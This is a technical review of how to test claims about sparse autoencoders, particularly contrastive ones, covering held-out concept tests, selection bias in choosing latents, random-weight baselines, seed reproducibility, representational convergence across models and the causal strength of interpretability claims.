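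|---|---|---|
| New examples | Texts about the trained concepts | The separation gap falls to the level of a plain SAE |
| New concepts | Concepts that appear in no training pair | The same, on those concepts |
| Other seeds | Starting weights and order of the data | The gap returns, but the latents point elsewhere |
| Other models and layers | The network that supplies the activations | The gain vanishes or reverses |
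| Other contrastive losses | The formula, with the same pairs | Examples have different neighbours |
| Other measures | The score | The gap grows, but no test of single latents or behaviour improves |

### Concepts the loss never saw

Zehavi and colleagues report separation gaps of 0.27 and 0.43 for contrastive SAEs and −0.01 for a plain one, measured on held-out activations across five seeds. But the held-out texts came from the same authors as the positives, so the gaps are evidence only about new examples of trained concepts. The benchmark's remaining authors can't serve as new concepts either, because training used their texts as negatives. A test on new concepts needs authors whose texts the contrastive term never used as positives or negatives.

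*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) says that a set of latents separates a concept if every example of the concept in the dataset activates all the latents and every other example leaves at least one inactive. This definition places no condition on inputs outside the dataset, so a latent can perfectly separate the dogs in a dataset of dogs and cars and still activate on a wolf.

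A test on new concepts could go like this:

1. Divide the concepts at random, for example 30 for training and 10 for testing. Keep every text about a test concept, including paraphrases, out of the contrastive term.
2. Train the contrastive SAE and its controls on the same activations, with several seeds and about the same number of active latents.
3. Measure the separation gap on the test concepts.
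4. For each test concept, choose latents on half of its texts and score them on the other half.
5. Fit a dense probe (a linear classifier on the full activations) to the same texts.
6. Ablate the chosen latents, and compare the effect with that of ablating random active latents.

The third step should also compare the test concepts with each other. A latent that fires on all biographies would separate ten new authors from encyclopedia text without distinguishing the authors from each other. The dense probe tests whether the activations contain the concept in linear form. If the probe fails too, they probably don't, and the SAE isn't the cause.

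One way to express the result is the share of the gain that carries over:

$$T=\frac{\Delta C_{\text{new}}^{\text{contrastive}}-\Delta C_{\text{new}}^{\text{plain}}}{\Delta C_{\text{trained}}^{\text{contrastive}}-\Delta C_{\text{trained}}^{\text{plain}}}.$$

The best gap that Zehavi and colleagues measured gives a denominator of 0.43 + 0.01 = 0.44. If the gap on new authors were 0.10 with the contrastive SAE and −0.01 with the plain one, $T$ would be 0.25. The error bars should treat each concept as one observation, so ten test authors give ten data points, however many tokens their texts contain.

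The controls show which part of the loss is responsible. The full loss is $-\log A^+ +\log(A^++A^-)$, where $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the sums from the section on non-negative codes.

| Control | Term added to reconstruction | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | None | The contrastive term as a whole |
| Pull only | $-\log A^+$ | The push |
| Push only | $\log A^-$ | The pull |
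| Shuffled pairs | The full loss, with concept labels assigned at random | The meaning of the pairs |

The shuffled control is the easiest to overlook. It is needed because a contrastive term may change the codes in ways unrelated to the concepts. For instance, it may suppress latents that fire on everything, which alone can lower the cosine between unrelated texts. If an SAE trained on shuffled pairs separates new concepts as well as one trained on the true pairs, the effect is general, but the SAE learned nothing from the true pairs about what makes a concept. If training on the true pairs separates new concepts no better than reconstruction alone, the geometry is specific to the trained concepts.

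Pull-only and push-only runs need their own tuning. They should keep cosine similarity, unlike the pull-only experiment on text described earlier, and each loss should be weighted so that all the SAEs reconstruct about equally well.

### The best of many latents

Choosing a latent and scoring it on the same texts can make a chance result look like a real one. Suppose a researcher has 20 texts with a concept, 20 without it, and an SAE with 16,384 latents, and ranks the latents by AUROC (also called AUC; guessing gives 0.5).

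For a latent unrelated to the concept, and with no tied values, the AUROC has mean 0.5 and variance

$$\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. With 20 of each, the standard deviation is 0.092. The highest of 16,384 independent draws from a bell curve lies about four standard deviations above the mean, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. The exact distribution has thinner tails and gives about 0.85. Either figure would look like a good detector in a results table, yet on fresh texts the winner would have an expected score of 0.5.

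Adding data helps much more than shrinking the dictionary. With 200 texts of each kind, the best uninformative latent reaches only about 0.61. Cutting the dictionary to a quarter of its size would lower the original figure by only about 0.02.

Real latents have tied values and are not independent. If each latent fires on only 10% of texts, most texts tie at zero, and the best of 16,384 latents scores about 0.70 by chance. Latents that fire together also count as fewer independent draws. The safest way to set the baseline for a given SAE is to repeatedly shuffle the labels, rerun the whole selection, and record the best score.

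A fresh set of texts removes the bias, but it has to be large enough. With 20 new positives and 20 new negatives, an uninformative latent still scores above 0.65 about one time in twenty.

The same problem arises when researchers choose between trained SAEs. Dokme and Vishwanath compared 29 configurations of their video SAE and recommended the best one for each goal. The problem is small for classification, where the best contrastive SAE beat the plain one by 2.2 points. The accuracy of a configuration varied between seeds with a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points, so picking the highest of 29 equally good configurations would add only about 0.6 points.

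Their ablation evidence that contrastive training concentrates information in a few latents is more open to selection bias, because they used the checkpoint of each variant that was most sensitive to ablation. Their control, zeroing random latents, can't correct for that choice. A better design would choose the checkpoint by some other criterion and then run the ablation once.

### When the measure produces the result

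Dokme and Vishwanath also found that the monosemanticity score is misleading as usually computed. The score is the average pairwise cosine similarity between the clips that activate a latent most, with more weight given to stronger activations. The similarities usually come from the network under study. Latents from the video network VideoMAE scored about 0.97, while those from the still-image network DINOv2 scored between 0.32 and 0.37. A reader would conclude from this gap that training on video gives much cleaner latents.

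When they recomputed the similarities with CLIP, every SAE on either network scored between 0.67 and 0.68. The large difference had depended on how each network spaces its points. If a network maps all clips into a narrow cone, even a random set of clips has a high average similarity.

Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that the two networks give equally monosemantic latents. That may be going too far. A score near 0.68 for everything could also mean that CLIP sees little difference between short clips of hands moving objects. To tell the two apart, one needs the average similarity $r$ of random pairs of clips, which allows a corrected score:

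$$\frac{\text{score}-r}{1-r}.$$

The latents would be barely better than chance on both networks if $r$ were 0.65, and much better if $r$ were 0.2.

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, propose a measure that is itself contrastive. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. In each pair, one story describes the subject in an extreme form and the other describes its opposite. For a computer, the first is about a machine of enormous power and the second about a device that can do nothing. The benchmark averages each latent over the tokens of each story, giving vectors $V_1$ and $V_2$, and takes the largest difference:

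$$\text{contrastive score}=\max_q |V_{1,q}-V_{2,q}|.$$

A second score measures independence as the largest deviation of $V_1+V_2$ from its average over all pairs. The final score is the sum of the two scores minus 0.25 times the SAE's sparsity level, so SAEs with many active latents score lower.

Both parts of the score are maxima over latents, so they tend to rise with the size of the dictionary. Gulko and colleagues compared SAEs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found that wider ones scored higher, which they interpret as better separation of features. But even if every difference were independent Gaussian noise, the expected maximum would rise from about 3.8 standard deviations for the smallest dictionary to 4.5 for the largest. Wider SAEs may well be better, but this score can't show that without a correction for width.

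The latent with the largest difference can also be irrelevant to the subject. The second story in each pair describes an opposite, often something weak or useless, so a single latent for a bleak tone could have the largest difference for many unrelated subjects. The benchmark would count each case as evidence that the SAE had captured the subject.

Gulko and colleagues say that they rescale the differences in their formula with min–max normalisation, which normally maps the largest value to 1, but their worked example has a contrastive score of 109.27. The calculation must therefore differ from the description. If it leaves the values unscaled, the score also depends on arbitrary units, because an SAE can make a latent larger and its decoder vector shorter without changing the reconstruction.

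In the benchmark's defence, its final score ranks pairs of SAEs in the same order as an established interpretability score 77% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But Gulko and colleagues chose the sparsity term's weight of 0.25 to maximise this agreement, and the correlation is 0.55 without that term. The established score comes from language models that describe latents and predict when they fire, and SAEs with partly random weights do nearly as well as fully trained ones on that kind of test.

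### Random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began by testing whether SAEs recover features when the true features are known. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE as many latents as there were directions. When all features were equally common, an SAE design called BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among its decoder vectors. A plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, every design explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones.

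For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some of the weights restricted:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting vectors, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

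They compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The reconstruction figures below are for an SAE design called JumpReLU, and the other figures are for one called BatchTopK. The editing score is higher when an intervention changes one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing the others.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
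|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing score | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Language models could also predict when latents would fire about as well from descriptions of soft-frozen latents (0.88) as of fully trained ones (0.90).

The soft-frozen SAE is only partly random. A unit vector with cosine 0.8 to its starting point has the form $0.8\,r+0.6\,w$, where $r$ is the random start and $w$ is a unit vector that training can choose freely at right angles to $r$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 is very large. The strictly frozen versions are a harder test of the claim that random directions suffice. They fell well short of the trained SAE on reconstruction and editing but nearly matched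 it on single-latent accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the near match to the size of the dictionary, since some of 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

Contrastive SAEs need the same control. Their extra loss acts on the codes, so a trained encoder can lower it whichever way the decoder vectors point. A frozen random decoder might give a large separation gap. If it did, researchers could not use the gap to tell whether the decoder vectors are meaningful directions, and would have to rely on interventions instead.

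Another null model randomises the network that supplies the activations. Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that SAEs can produce interpretable latents from transformers with random weights, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this as a case of high interpretability scores on random structure. This can happen because a random network still gives similar activations to repeated words, so an SAE can find a latent for a word that the network never learned anything about. An SAE on a trained network should beat this baseline before its latents are attributed to training.

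### Other seeds and other architectures

Training again with a new seed tests whether the latents are reproducible. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, a finding that *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises as partial overlap between seeds. It also describes a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which the latents that rarely matched across seeds were concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that did recur.

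This can happen with just two latents. One run may have the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No vector in the first run has a cosine above 0.71 with any vector in the second, but both pairs span the same plane, so the second run reproduces the plane but not the individual directions.

Stable gaps over five seeds, as in SCALPEL, are compatible with this. The gap is computed only from cosines between codes, so each seed could reach 0.43 with different latents. One should therefore match latents one to one across seeds and compare their decoder vectors and the texts that activate them. For contrastive SAEs, this would also test the theory, because the uniqueness theorem for non-negative codes implies that, under its assumptions, two runs differ only in the order of their coordinates. Large disagreement would mean that training hadn't reached the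 optimum or that the assumptions didn't hold.

Retraining an SAE with a new seed can't reveal a limitation that all runs share. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoder determines which shapes of concept an SAE can isolate. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, and in the paper's experiments on two-dimensional clusters, ReLU latents failed on a concept that no flat boundary could isolate. A TopK SAE allows every input the same number of active latents, so it poorly reconstructs concepts that vary in more dimensions than that number.

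SpaDE, an alternative encoder, measures the distance from an input to learned prototypes, so a latent can respond to a bounded region. It succeeded on both kinds of cluster. If a test on new concepts fails, researchers should therefore repeat it with a different encoder before attributing the failure to the contrastive loss.

### What it means for two models to agree

Researchers disagree about whether different networks learn the same geometry. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. They cited growing overlap between vision and language models in which image–caption pairs are nearest neighbours. Three studies from 2026 used other tests and drew different conclusions about how much the models share.

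Shi and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by ranking the tests by strength. Suppose one model places three inputs on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and another places them at 0, 1 and 10.

| What the models must share | First model | Second model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input's nearest neighbour | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | Yes |
| The order of all distances | 1 < 2 < 3 | 1 < 9 < 10 | Yes |
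| The distances, up to scale | 1 : 2 : 3 | 1 : 9 : 10 | No |

If two models have the same distances between inputs, they also have the same order of distances and the same neighbours, but the reverse doesn't follow. The full set of tests forms a lattice because some tests, such as comparing minimum spanning trees (the shortest networks of lines that connect all the points), are neither stronger nor weaker than some others. Comparing these trees added little, because about 88% of the tree edges that vision and language models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

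The result of a single test can depend on how many images it uses. Shi and colleagues compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models. The median overlap was 9.1% with 256 images and 0.85% with 16,384. The larger test requires finer agreement, because the ten nearest of 16,384 images are much closer than the ten nearest of 256. Chance overlap also fell, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so overlap relative to chance rose from about 2 times to 14 times. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap was nearly stable.

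Global similarity has a different problem. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' whole tables of similarities. With $m$ inputs randomly re-paired between the models, its expected value is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{m-1},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions the models use. With 1,024 inputs this is 0.05 for two models that each use 50 dimensions and 0.20 for two that use 200. One of the 2026 studies, by Gröger and colleagues, corrected for chance and found that larger models no longer looked more alike globally. It had taken the highest score over all pairs of layers before correcting. Shi and colleagues show that this order of steps can erase or reverse a trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three sizes neither figure means much. At fixed layers, the corrected trend kept its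 sign in all four model families.

That doesn't show the original hypothesis was right. In the BLOOMZ family, the trend at a middle layer was 0.70 when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to unit length, as Huh and colleagues had done, and −1.00 when they didn't clip. Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question.

These tests use only dot products, as the contrastive loss does, so they don't compare individual features. Two models could pass the strongest test in the lattice without sharing a single coordinate. Claims about latents require comparing the latents directly.

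### Two contrastive losses on the same pairs

The lattice also gives a precise way to ask whether the geometry depends on the choice of contrastive loss. Shi and colleagues compare InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss from the section on non-negative codes. They assume a finite set of inputs with true similarities $K(x,x')$, where $K(x,x)=1$. An anchor $x$ has the positive $x'$ with probability proportional to

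$$P(x')\,e^{K(x,x')/t}.$$

With a normalising constant that is the same for every anchor, the two losses recover different functions of $K$. InfoNCE at temperature $t$ matches the exponent, so its cosines converge to $K$. The spectral loss matches the ratio of probabilities itself, so after scaling to unit length its cosines converge to $e^{(K-1)/t}$. Squared distance on the sphere is $D=2(1-K)$, which means that the spectral loss turns each $D$ into

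$$g(D)=2\big(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\big).$$

This function always increases, so it preserves the order of the distances. But it compresses the large ones, as the case of $t=0.5$ shows:

| Squared distance with InfoNCE | With the spectral loss |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 |
| 2.0 | 1.73 |

The largest distance is ten times the smallest with InfoNCE and less than five times with the spectral loss. Lowering InfoNCE's own temperature below $t$ has a milder effect, since it multiplies all squared distances by the same number.

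Shi and colleagues checked the theorem by computing the minimisers of both losses on sampled data and comparing how they ordered the 28 distances between eight inputs. With up to $2^{28}$ examples (about 270 million), the two orders never matched exactly. With $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion), they matched in 94 of 96 pairs of runs. Even with the largest samples, the geometries still differed by the amount the theorem predicts, and undoing $g$ made them agree.

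Trained networks contradicted the prediction. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with each loss on 500,000 pictures from CIFAR-5m, a large dataset in the style of CIFAR-10. All 64 pairs of networks failed even the test on neighbours, which is near the bottom of the lattice. Allowing any increasing curve removed only 15% of the disagreement left after the best straight-line fit between the two sets of distances. It would have removed all of it if one set were simply a bent version of the other.

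The theorem assumes that the network can place every input freely and that the sampled pairs cover the relation between inputs well. Real training satisfies neither assumption. With ordinary image alterations, two views of a photograph may be each other's only positives, so the loss gives no direct information about which other photographs are similar. That information has to come from the architecture and the optimiser. Results obtained with InfoNCE therefore need repeating with another contrastive loss, even if the pairs stay the same.

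### Claims about mechanisms

Suppose a separation gap survived all of these changes. Would it show that the model uses the separated direction? Joshi and colleagues argue that it would not, because the gap is an association. They sort claims by Pearl's ladder of causation, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- An association says that a latent is active when the model refuses a request.
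- An intervention says that changing the latent changes how often the model refuses.
- A counterfactual says that on one particular prompt, which the model answered, changing the latent would have made it refuse.

Evidence for a weaker claim, such as association, doesn't establish a stronger one, such as causation. A latent may be associated with refusals only because an earlier layer detects harmful wording, and this detection separately causes both the latent's activation and the refusal. The association could then hold on every dataset in which harmful wording leads to refusal, and fail on one in which it doesn't. Intervening on the latent can expose this, because changing its activation should leave the refusals unchanged.

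Ablating a latent can show that it affects behaviour on the tested prompts, but other mechanisms may produce the same behaviour on other prompts. The data also limit which concepts an experiment can distinguish. If only one author in a dataset was born in Lisbon, no experiment on that dataset can distinguish a latent for the author from a latent for Lisbon. Adding a second author from Lisbon would make it possible to tell them apart.

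Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This was a pilot study, and it assigned rungs partly by the papers' verbs, such as "encodes", which some researchers mean only loosely. Joshi and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that success on well-chosen practical tasks is enough to justify a method, whatever it reveals about mechanisms. That seems right for a filter that will only be used on the kind of text it was tested on. The causal question matters when people expect the method to work on other kinds of text.

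In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) applied much of such a protocol to ordinary SAEs. They looked for latents that predict when two Gemma 3 models will answer incorrectly on eight multiple-choice datasets. They used about 60% of the questions for discovery, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and varied the prompt wording and the order of the answers. To screen out artefacts, they ranked the latents by how strongly each depended on the correct answer's letter, the prompt template, the answer order and the properties of the text. They excluded any latent in the top fifth on any of these measures.

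They then changed one latent at a time on the test questions and compared the effects with those of changing random active latents. Changing the selected latents shifted the model's preference between answers more and corrected more wrong answers, but corrections were still rare. The direction of the effect was also unstable when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the answers, so although the latents predicted errors, changing them did not reliably correct those errors.

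A weakness of the screening is that its artefact test ranks latents against each other, so many must fail whatever they represent. If the four rankings were unrelated, 59% of all latents would land in the top fifth of at least one and so fail, and the share would be higher for latents that had to pass on several datasets. In an adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting false statements, 95.5% of the latents failed. A comparison with shuffled prompts and answer letters would show how much of that figure reflects real dependence on format.
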